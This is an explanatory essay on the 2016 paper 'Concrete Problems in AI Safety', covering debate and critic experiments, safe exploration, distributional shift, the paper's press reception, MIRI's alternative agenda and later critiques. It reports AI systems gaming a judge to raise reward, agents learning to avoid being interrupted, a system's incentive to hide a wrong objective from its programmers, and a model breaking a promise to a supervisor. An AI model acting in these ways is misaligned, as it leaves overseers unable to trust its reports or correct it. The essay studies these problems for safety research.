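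With the judge alone, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while the reward kept rising because the model was learning to convince the judge. The researchers then added a critic, which earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. This resembles the adversarial reward function that Amodei and his co-authors had suggested as a defence against reward hacking. With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7 percent and held up through much more training. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. But in early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The method worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words.

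Debate can also help human judges, though only modestly so far. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between two claims about unfamiliar science and technology before and after reading a debate between AI models. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, where guessing would give 50. When weaker AI models judged the debates, the results were mixed, and some became less accurate. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

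### Exploring without disaster

Even an agent that sees its reward on every step has to explore by sometimes trying an action that doesn't look best on the evidence so far. Under a common rule called epsilon-greedy, the agent acts at random a small fraction of the time. An agent that acts ten times a second and chooses at random 1 percent of the time makes about 360 random moves an hour. In an Atari game, the worst of these moves loses some points or a life, but a random move may fly a robot helicopter into the ground.

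Amodei and colleagues warned that more sophisticated exploration could do more damage than random moves, because some methods follow one exploratory plan for a long time, even if it is a bad one. Yet they thought that agents could often avoid danger with very little knowledge. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know almost nothing about tigers to see that the book is safer.

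Engineers usually deal with this by writing safeguards by hand. Whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground, for instance, a fixed routine overrides the learned policy and spins the propellers to gain height. This works well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand. An agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation could fail in too many ways for anyone to list.

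Researchers had arguably studied safe exploration more than the other four problems, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted the existing work into six approaches. One is to change what the agent maximises, so that rare disasters count for more. Suppose a cautious policy always earns 10 points, while a risky one earns 12 points 99 times in 100 and loses 100 points the other time. The risky policy averages 10.88 points, so an agent that maximises its average score chooses it, while an agent that maximises its worst result chooses the cautious one. Other versions penalise variation in the reward or limit the probability of a very bad outcome. In 2016 researchers had yet to test these methods with deep neural networks.

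An agent can also start from expert demonstrations, which may remove the need to explore or at least let designers limit how far it strays from what the expert did. Or it can learn what is dangerous by making mistakes in a simulator, then behave more conservatively in the real world. It will probably always need to explore the real world to some extent, because no simulator captures a complicated situation perfectly.

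Bounded exploration lets the agent explore freely inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, since a person or another program has time to rescue it. With a model of the environment, the agent can check in advance whether an action would take it out of the safe region. Trusted policy oversight is similar, but relies on a policy that designers already trust. The quadcopter may dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy could still pull it out of the dive in time.

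The remaining approach is for the agent to ask a person before doing anything risky, which raises the problem of scalable oversight again. The agent may explore too often or too fast for people to keep up. It also has to judge which actions are risky enough to ask about, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer, which is not trivial if it is flying a helicopter.

To compare such methods, Amodei and colleagues wanted a set of toy environments with many kinds of trap. The traps would have enough in common for a careful agent to foresee them, but not so much that it could memorise them. The eventual goal was a single design that could avoid catastrophe in every environment.

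### When use differs from training

Even a system that isn't exploring can be dangerous if its situation changes and it carries on as before, a problem called distributional shift. A cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet might try to wash one with soap. Worse, a system may have no sign that anything is wrong. A medical classifier can give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no doctor looks at the case, and a safety check that relies on a learned vision system can fail when that system does.

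Amodei and colleagues call the training distribution p0 and the distribution in use p*. Designers usually have many labelled examples (inputs paired with correct answers) from p0 and few or none from p*. The model should perform well on p* most of the time and be able to detect when it is performing badly.

One approach assumes covariate shift, which means that some inputs may become more or less common after training, but a given input still has the same correct output. If x is an input, such as a recording, and y is the correct output, such as its transcript, the assumption is p0(y|x) = p*(y|x), where p0 is the distribution in training and p* is the distribution in use. If this holds, designers can correct for the change by weighting each training example by p*(x)/p0(x), which is how many times as common that input is in use as in training.

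Here is an illustrative example, which treats all clean recordings as one kind of input and all noisy recordings as another.

| | Clean speech | Noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training data, p0 | 90% | 10% |
| Share in use, p* | 50% | 50% |
| Error rate | 5% | 40% |
| Weight, p*/p0 | about 0.56 | 5 |

On data like the training data, the recogniser's expected error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. In use, the same recogniser's expected error is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%.

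The weights let designers find this out without transcribing any recordings from p*. Suppose they test the recogniser on 1,000 recordings from p0, and it gets 45 of the 900 clean ones and 40 of the 100 noisy ones wrong. Weighted, these errors count as 25 and 200, which gives an error rate of 225 in 1,000, or 22.5%. Designers can also retrain the model with the same weights, so that each noisy recording counts nine times as much as a clean one.

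The method becomes less reliable as the two distributions move apart. If only 1 percent of the training data were noisy, each noisy recording would have a weight of 50, and one extra mistake among the ten noisy recordings in the test would raise the estimated error by 5 percentage points. If the training data held no noisy speech, calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero, and there would be no noisy recordings to apply it to. An estimate based on the clean recordings would stay at 5 percent, but the true error would be at least 22.5 percent, assuming that a recogniser trained without noisy speech does no better on it than one trained with a little.

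Even when the weights are well behaved, the assumption behind them may be false, and designers can't test it without correct answers from p*. Many people in the southern United States pronounce "pen" like "pin". A recogniser trained on speakers who distinguish the two words learns that this sound means "pin", but for its new users it sometimes means "pen". The new recordings resemble the training recordings, so the weights and the estimated error barely change, and the recogniser confidently writes the wrong word. Amodei and colleagues considered an untestable assumption a particular problem for safety because it can fail silently in this way.

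Partially specified models rely on weaker assumptions. Suppose the time needed to clean an office is two minutes per desk plus random variation that averages zero for offices of every size. Designers can learn the two-minute figure from small offices and use it for large ones without knowing anything else about the variation. Economists have developed many tools of this sort. The two-minute rule still has to hold in large offices, though, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left open whether such methods could handle anything as complicated as modern machine learning.

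A related idea is to model only the system's mistakes. For instance, if several recognisers make errors independently, the pattern of their disagreements on unlabelled recordings can show how often each is wrong. This could work even when the new data look nothing like the old, because the method only has to detect that the error is large, not produce a good transcript. The system could then ask a person for help, fall back on a cautious policy or, if it can move, go closer to the speaker.

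### A recogniser that can tell when it is wrong

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a speech system as the demonstration, which suited its authors because they had seen speech recognisers fail this way. Researchers would train the system on a standard dataset and test it on noisy and accented speech. It would not have to transcribe this speech well, but its confidence would have to be calibrated, so that words to which it gave 80 percent confidence were correct about 80 percent of the time.

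Recognisers have improved greatly since then, but unevenly. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used systems in difficult conditions. Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 3.8 percent on clean read speech and 52.7 percent on very short utterances. Some systems output plausible phrases that nobody had spoken. People who listened to samples from the benchmark had an average error rate of 4.7 percent.

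Speech recognition systems' confidence is more reliable than it was, except in heavy noise. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, found that a version of OpenAI's Whisper was reasonably well calibrated on clean and moderately noisy speech, although nobody had trained it for that. In the heaviest noise, 22 percent of its output was wrong despite confidence of at least 70 percent. *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* (2026) reported worse results for a smaller version. On the 100 noisy recordings where it was most confident, its word error rate was 84 percent, higher than on the whole test set.

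Huo and colleagues cut the average calibration error in heavy noise by 58 percent with a small add-on model, but they had trained it on speech with the same artificial noise, and it made calibration worse at some milder noise levels. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, came closer to the 2016 challenge by training on audiobooks and testing on recordings from a different collection. The largest gap between confidence and accuracy at any confidence level was 4.5 percentage points on audiobooks and 19.6 on the other recordings. They concluded that their method fails when training and use differ seriously, as with clean and noisy speech. Retraining it on 20,000 utterances from the new collection reduced the gap to 6.7 points, but that requires correct transcripts from p*, which designers usually don't have.

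## How was the paper released, and how was it received?

Amodei and colleagues submitted their paper to arXiv through Steinhardt's account at 13:37 UTC on Tuesday, 21 June 2016, early morning in California. Steinhardt uploaded a second version on 25 July. It has 29 pages, and its files are only one kilobyte larger than the first version's, so the changes were probably small.

Google and OpenAI each announced the paper in a blog post. OpenAI's post, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), by Christiano and Greg Brockman, one of the laboratory's founders, is dated 21 June. Google's post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, by Olah (2016), is now dated 22 June. Each post describes the paper as released that day, so one of the dates is probably a day off. The 21st is more likely to be right because it matches the arXiv record, and because Karnofsky, in a short post recommending the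 paper on Wednesday the 22nd, wrote that it was released "earlier this week".

The two posts presented the paper differently. Olah began by reassuring readers that Google believed AI was likely to be overwhelmingly useful. He called most earlier discussion of its risks "very hypothetical and speculative", and described the five problems as long-term research questions that were "minor issues today" but would matter for future systems.

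Christiano and Brockman credited Google Brain with leading the work and wrote for a narrower audience. They said many machine-learning researchers had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. They answered that the problems were very practical and that some were already being added to OpenAI Gym, the laboratory's collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. They gave examples a researcher could set up, such as an agent that must learn to navigate without ever falling off a ledge. They were especially pleased that several institutions had worked together, and asked readers to get in touch about future joint papers.

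One post described the list as long-term questions, and the other described it as practical work. These descriptions are compatible, since a failure that does no harm in a small system may still be worth studying there. But "minor today" was easy to misread, and at least one reporter misread it.

### Housekeeping robots in the news

Journalists had already written about AI safety that month, after Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Safely Interruptible Agents*. An agent that loses reward whenever somebody stops it may learn to avoid being stopped, and Orseau and Armstrong had worked out how to prevent this in certain reinforcement-learning agents. Android Authority covered the work on 4 June in *Google making it possible to securely stop AI robots from causing harm* (2016). The Future of Humanity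 Institute counted more than 100 articles that mentioned it, and the idea of a kill switch for rogue machines presumably drew many of the journalists who wrote them.

eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016) connected the two papers on 23 June. It placed the new one "barely two weeks" after the kill switch, though the gap was at least seventeen days, and saw in the pair a deepening interest at Google. MIT Technology Review described the company as looking for a middle way between people who feared superintelligent machines and experts who thought such speculation was harming the field.

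Wired's story emphasized the contrast with science fiction. Perlongo (2016), in *Forget Doomsday AI—Google Is Worried about Housekeeping Bots Gone Bad*, shared it with readers of the robotics site Robohub on 22 June. ZDNet had a similar headline, about a cleaning robot that doesn't cheat, but covered the paper in more detail than most. Its article described score tampering and trip wires, and reported that the authors thought a full solution to reward hacking "seems very difficult". It also mentioned that OpenAI had just announced that it wanted to build a real robot for household chores.

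Jack Clark wrote the story for Bloomberg. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, and in the company's filmed conversation among its founders he recalls trying to interview Amodei at a conference in 2015. He left journalism for AI in 2016, and by December he and Amodei were writing together about OpenAI's looping racing boat. The CIOL trade-press article *Google researching on how to build an honest robot* compared the authors' task to a financial regulator's, which is to write rules that let firms pursue their goals without finding ways around the rules.

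Several writers found the paper funny. Engadget's *Google's AI fears are adorably mundane, for now* (2016) told readers to put away their plans for an underground bunker. A writer at Gizmodo, under a headline that called Google's rules more boring than Isaac Asimov's, suggested that some parents might want the company's help with children who hide their mess instead of cleaning it up. Boing Boing's *Cataloging the problems facing AI researchers* (2016) also compared the paper's problems to those in parenting and management books, but more warmly, calling the paper "excellent, eminently readable."

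Other outlets got the paper wrong. 9to5Google's *Google formulates real-life version of Asimov's three laws of robotics* presented a list of open questions as a set of laws. New Atlas said the authors had found the problems relatively easy to overcome with existing technology. It may have misread Olah's phrase "minor issues today", but a problem that does little damage can still be hard to solve.

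Amodei was satisfied with the coverage. He told Baum, in the interview that Conn introduced, that most headlines had been along the lines of Google getting practical about AI concerns, and that the media had understood the paper better than he expected. He was right that most reporters presented the authors as sensible engineers and avoided references to the *Terminator* films. It is less clear whether readers took the problems seriously, because many of the jokes depended on the problems being trivial.

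That message was also useful to Google's management. Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had recently dismissed fears that machines would outsmart and destroy people. The Gizmodo writer wondered why Schmidt's company was then working on a kill switch. Soon afterwards Schmidt published a defence of safety research, which MIRI quoted in its July newsletter: "The right course is not to panic—it's to get to work." On 29 June, The Robot Report pointed out that he had tried to calm such fears before and that Google had a lot to gain from AI.

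### Etzioni's remark

Amodei also told Baum that AI researchers had been "extremely positive". He cited Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI and a prominent critic of warnings about long-term risk. According to Amodei, Etzioni had said that these were the right people asking the right questions.

The remark comes from the article in MIT Technology Review, where it continues, "As for the right answers—time will tell." Etzioni had complained that earlier discussions were too vague for scientists and engineers to use. He thought the new scenarios were specific enough for real research, but that it was still unclear whether the experiments would be of practical use, a doubt Amodei left out.

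Etzioni's response, even with its second half, is the best evidence that the paper won over a sceptic, because he was not among the authors' friends and had publicly taken the other side. He praised the framing, which the authors had set out to change. But he is also the only outside AI researcher whom Amodei named. Amodei said he had never met anyone who thought nobody should work on such problems, and Baum replied that people who ignored the problems might be the bigger obstacle. When Baum was an engineer, colleagues had listened politely to his concerns about social impact and then told him to get back to work. Amodei had heard researchers say that safety was somebody else's job, and he didn't mind as long as enough people in the field took it on. He thought the number doing so had been too low a year earlier but was rising.

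### Praise from friends

People who worried about long-term risk liked the paper too, although it set their scenarios aside. On 22 June, Krakovna (2016) of the Future of Life Institute called it "a milestone" in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*. She thought the set of problems was comprehensive, "though likely non-exhaustive", and relevant to advanced AI as well as to cleaning robots. She singled out the difficulty of specifying what it means for an agent to have a low impact on its environment while still doing its job well.

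In a post on Open Philanthropy's blog the same day, Karnofsky wrote that he was "very excited" about the paper. He recommended it to anyone who wanted to know whether research could reduce the risks of advanced AI, or what sort of research Open Philanthropy, which made grants, would most like to fund. He also disclosed that four of the six authors were "friends and technical advisors" of Open Philanthropy, but did not say which four.

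The effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, treated the paper as a sign of its own progress in its newsletter. Under the words "AI safety research is getting traction", the *EA Newsletter* (2016) identified Amodei and Christiano as effective altruists. Christiano was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Readers of the news stories could easily have thought the authors were engineers with no connection to the people who feared superintelligence.

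The Future of Life Institute had helped fund Christiano's work on the paper, and Karnofsky had discussed it with the authors before it came out, so both had reason to praise it whatever its quality. MIRI's newsletter called the paper "a very promising new AI safety research agenda". That praise is better evidence of the paper's quality, because Amodei and Steinhardt had argued with MIRI's leaders for years and the paper took the opposite approach to theirs.

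The paper drew little discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many readers already took the danger from AI seriously. One commenter in the thread *[LINK] Concrete problems in AI safety* liked that the robot failures did not resemble a *Terminator* film, since people might then discuss them more seriously. Others soon moved on to whether anyone could confine a superintelligent program inside a sealed computer, which the paper did not cover.

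"Extremely positive" is therefore a fair description of what people said in public that summer, including people who rarely agreed with one another. But the phrase comes from one of the six authors, who was promoting the paper, and most of the specialists who praised it in print already knew at least one of the six.

### What MIRI would have added

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, from MIRI, was the most detailed alternative. In it, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) proposed eight research topics. They considered the Google-led agenda valuable and, "appropriately, more concrete" than theirs. The two agendas overlapped a good deal, partly because conversations with Christiano had inspired some of MIRI's topics. Both included limiting side effects, and Taylor and colleagues regarded recognising unfamiliar data as the same technical challenge as distributional shift.

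Taylor and colleagues also wanted ways to train systems that have no default incentive to deceive their operators, manipulate them or compete for scarce resources. The five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" do not single this out. If programmers discover that a system has the wrong objective, they will want to correct it. A system that understands this has a reason to hide the mistake, because it is less likely to achieve its present objective once somebody has given it a new one. The cleaning robot that closes its eyes is exploiting a bad measure of cleanliness. A robot with this further incentive would also try to stop its owner from finding out that the measure was bad.

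Taylor and colleagues also set a higher standard for solutions, wanting guarantees that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. Amodei and his co-authors had proposed a speech recogniser with calibrated confidence. Taylor and colleagues considered a related method, conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that contains the correct one about 95 percent of the time. That still allows about 500 misses in 10,000 decisions. They judged the method insufficient for systems in which a single error could be disastrous.

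They also wouldn't accept a method as a long-term solution if it works only because the system hasn't discovered some fact or thought of some strategy. That excludes trip wires and hiding from the agent how its reward arises, two of the proposed defences against reward hacking.

In the interview with Baum, Amodei replied that the difference was mostly tactical. He thought Bostrom's scenarios were what would happen if side effects or reward hacking occurred in a system more powerful than people, so work on the ordinary versions should help with the extreme ones. He also valued what he called the empirical feedback loop, in which a researcher suspects that a system has a problem, tests it, finds that it has one part of the problem and not another, and tries again. He was glad somebody was thinking about the extreme cases, but thought there was nothing yet to test them on.

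The disagreement depends on whether weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. They plausibly do for side effects and reward hacking. But an agent that doesn't know its programmers might rewrite it has no motive to hide its flaws from them, so no experiment in 2016 could have shown much about that motive. By 2026 researchers could test whether language models would break a promise to a supervisor to get a task done, as the study of OpenAI's o3 did. Amodei had wanted experiments of this kind, and this one addressed the kind of problem MIRI had said was missing.

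### Accidents outside the laboratory

Raji and Dobbe (2024), who studied AI products already in use, raised a different objection in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They found real cases that seemed to fit three of the five problems. They agreed that the 2016 paper's vocabulary covered a range of failures, but thought it missed the main causes, which they saw in companies, users and the way people deployed the systems.

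Raji and Dobbe used two fatal car crashes as examples for safe exploration. On 7 May 2016, about six weeks before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, a Tesla driver died near Williston, Florida, when the car's Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The car did not slow down or sound a warning. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Raji and Dobbe argued that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads and should have expected such failures.

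The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes in the United States, also found causes outside the software. Uber's operator had been distracted by a phone throughout the trip. Managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and the board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In the Tesla case, it cited the driver's overreliance on automation and a steering-wheel check that failed to keep him engaged. Orseau and Armstrong had studied how to stop an agent from resisting interruption, but the Tesla did not resist. Its driver could have taken over at any time but was not ready to.

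Raji and Dobbe illustrated side effects with the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve the company's film recommendations that led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' private records. They questioned the assumption that designers mean well and merely forget something. A company may know that its system harms other people and go ahead because the system is profitable. They also pointed to harms that occur before a system takes any action, such as collecting millions of faces to train facial recognition, or paying workers poorly to label disturbing images.

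The example for scalable oversight was a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept the system from learning from patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. In 2018 regulators approved a drug for tumours with a particular mutation, based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

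This shows how a substitute that is easier to check than the real objective can go out of date. Raji and Dobbe also present the closure of the Houston project as a result, but that can't be right, because their own source for the closure appeared in 2017, the year before the drug did. Still, they usefully suggest that when nobody can check an objective, the right response is sometimes to use machine learning for something else. They point to IBM's work on genetic data, which is structured and consistently recorded, as the most successful Watson product.

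One can answer that Amodei and his co-authors set out to cover only unintended harm from poorly designed systems, not harm that a company knowingly accepts. The technical failures were also real. If Uber's software had recognised the pedestrian, she might have lived even with a distracted operator and negligent managers. Raji and Dobbe also picked a few cases to fit the categories, so their paper can't show how often institutions are mostly to blame.

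A narrower version of Raji and Dobbe's objection still holds. A car could pass every test the 2016 paper proposed and still be dangerous if the company operating it ignores its own safety procedures. They wanted researchers to derive safety problems from investigations of actual accidents, and to let the people affected help decide what counts as safe. Amodei also wanted evidence, but he expected to get it from experiments on learning systems, which don't involve a company's management.

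Dobbe (2025) continued the argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, directing it at the International AI Safety Report, a large expert review of the risks of advanced AI.

### "Not really the right problems"

The paper was still well regarded in June 2018, when Sodhani (2018), in a guest post for the Future of Life Institute, called it one of the most important pieces on AI safety and an excellent introduction to the subject.

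In a later conversation among Anthropic's founders, one of them remembers that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was the first mainstream paper on AI safety. The speaker who had gathered support for it inside Google Brain, almost certainly Olah, one of its lead authors, then says that its list of problems "hasn't held up that well" and that these are "not really the right problems". He still thinks the paper was "a pretty important moment" when seen as an exercise in building consensus that the subject was real and worth taking seriously.

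Olah doesn't say which problems would have been the right ones, and nobody in the room asks. His verdict seems too harsh on at least two of the five. Researchers at leading laboratories were still publishing experiments on reward hacking and scalable oversight in 2026, under the same names. The verdict is easier to accept for the example of the robot and the vase, since the systems that came to worry people most were language models, which the paper's examples did not cover. Olah also works at a company that he and Amodei founded partly out of concern for safety, and he may be holding his own work to a standard that few research agendas from 2016 would meet.
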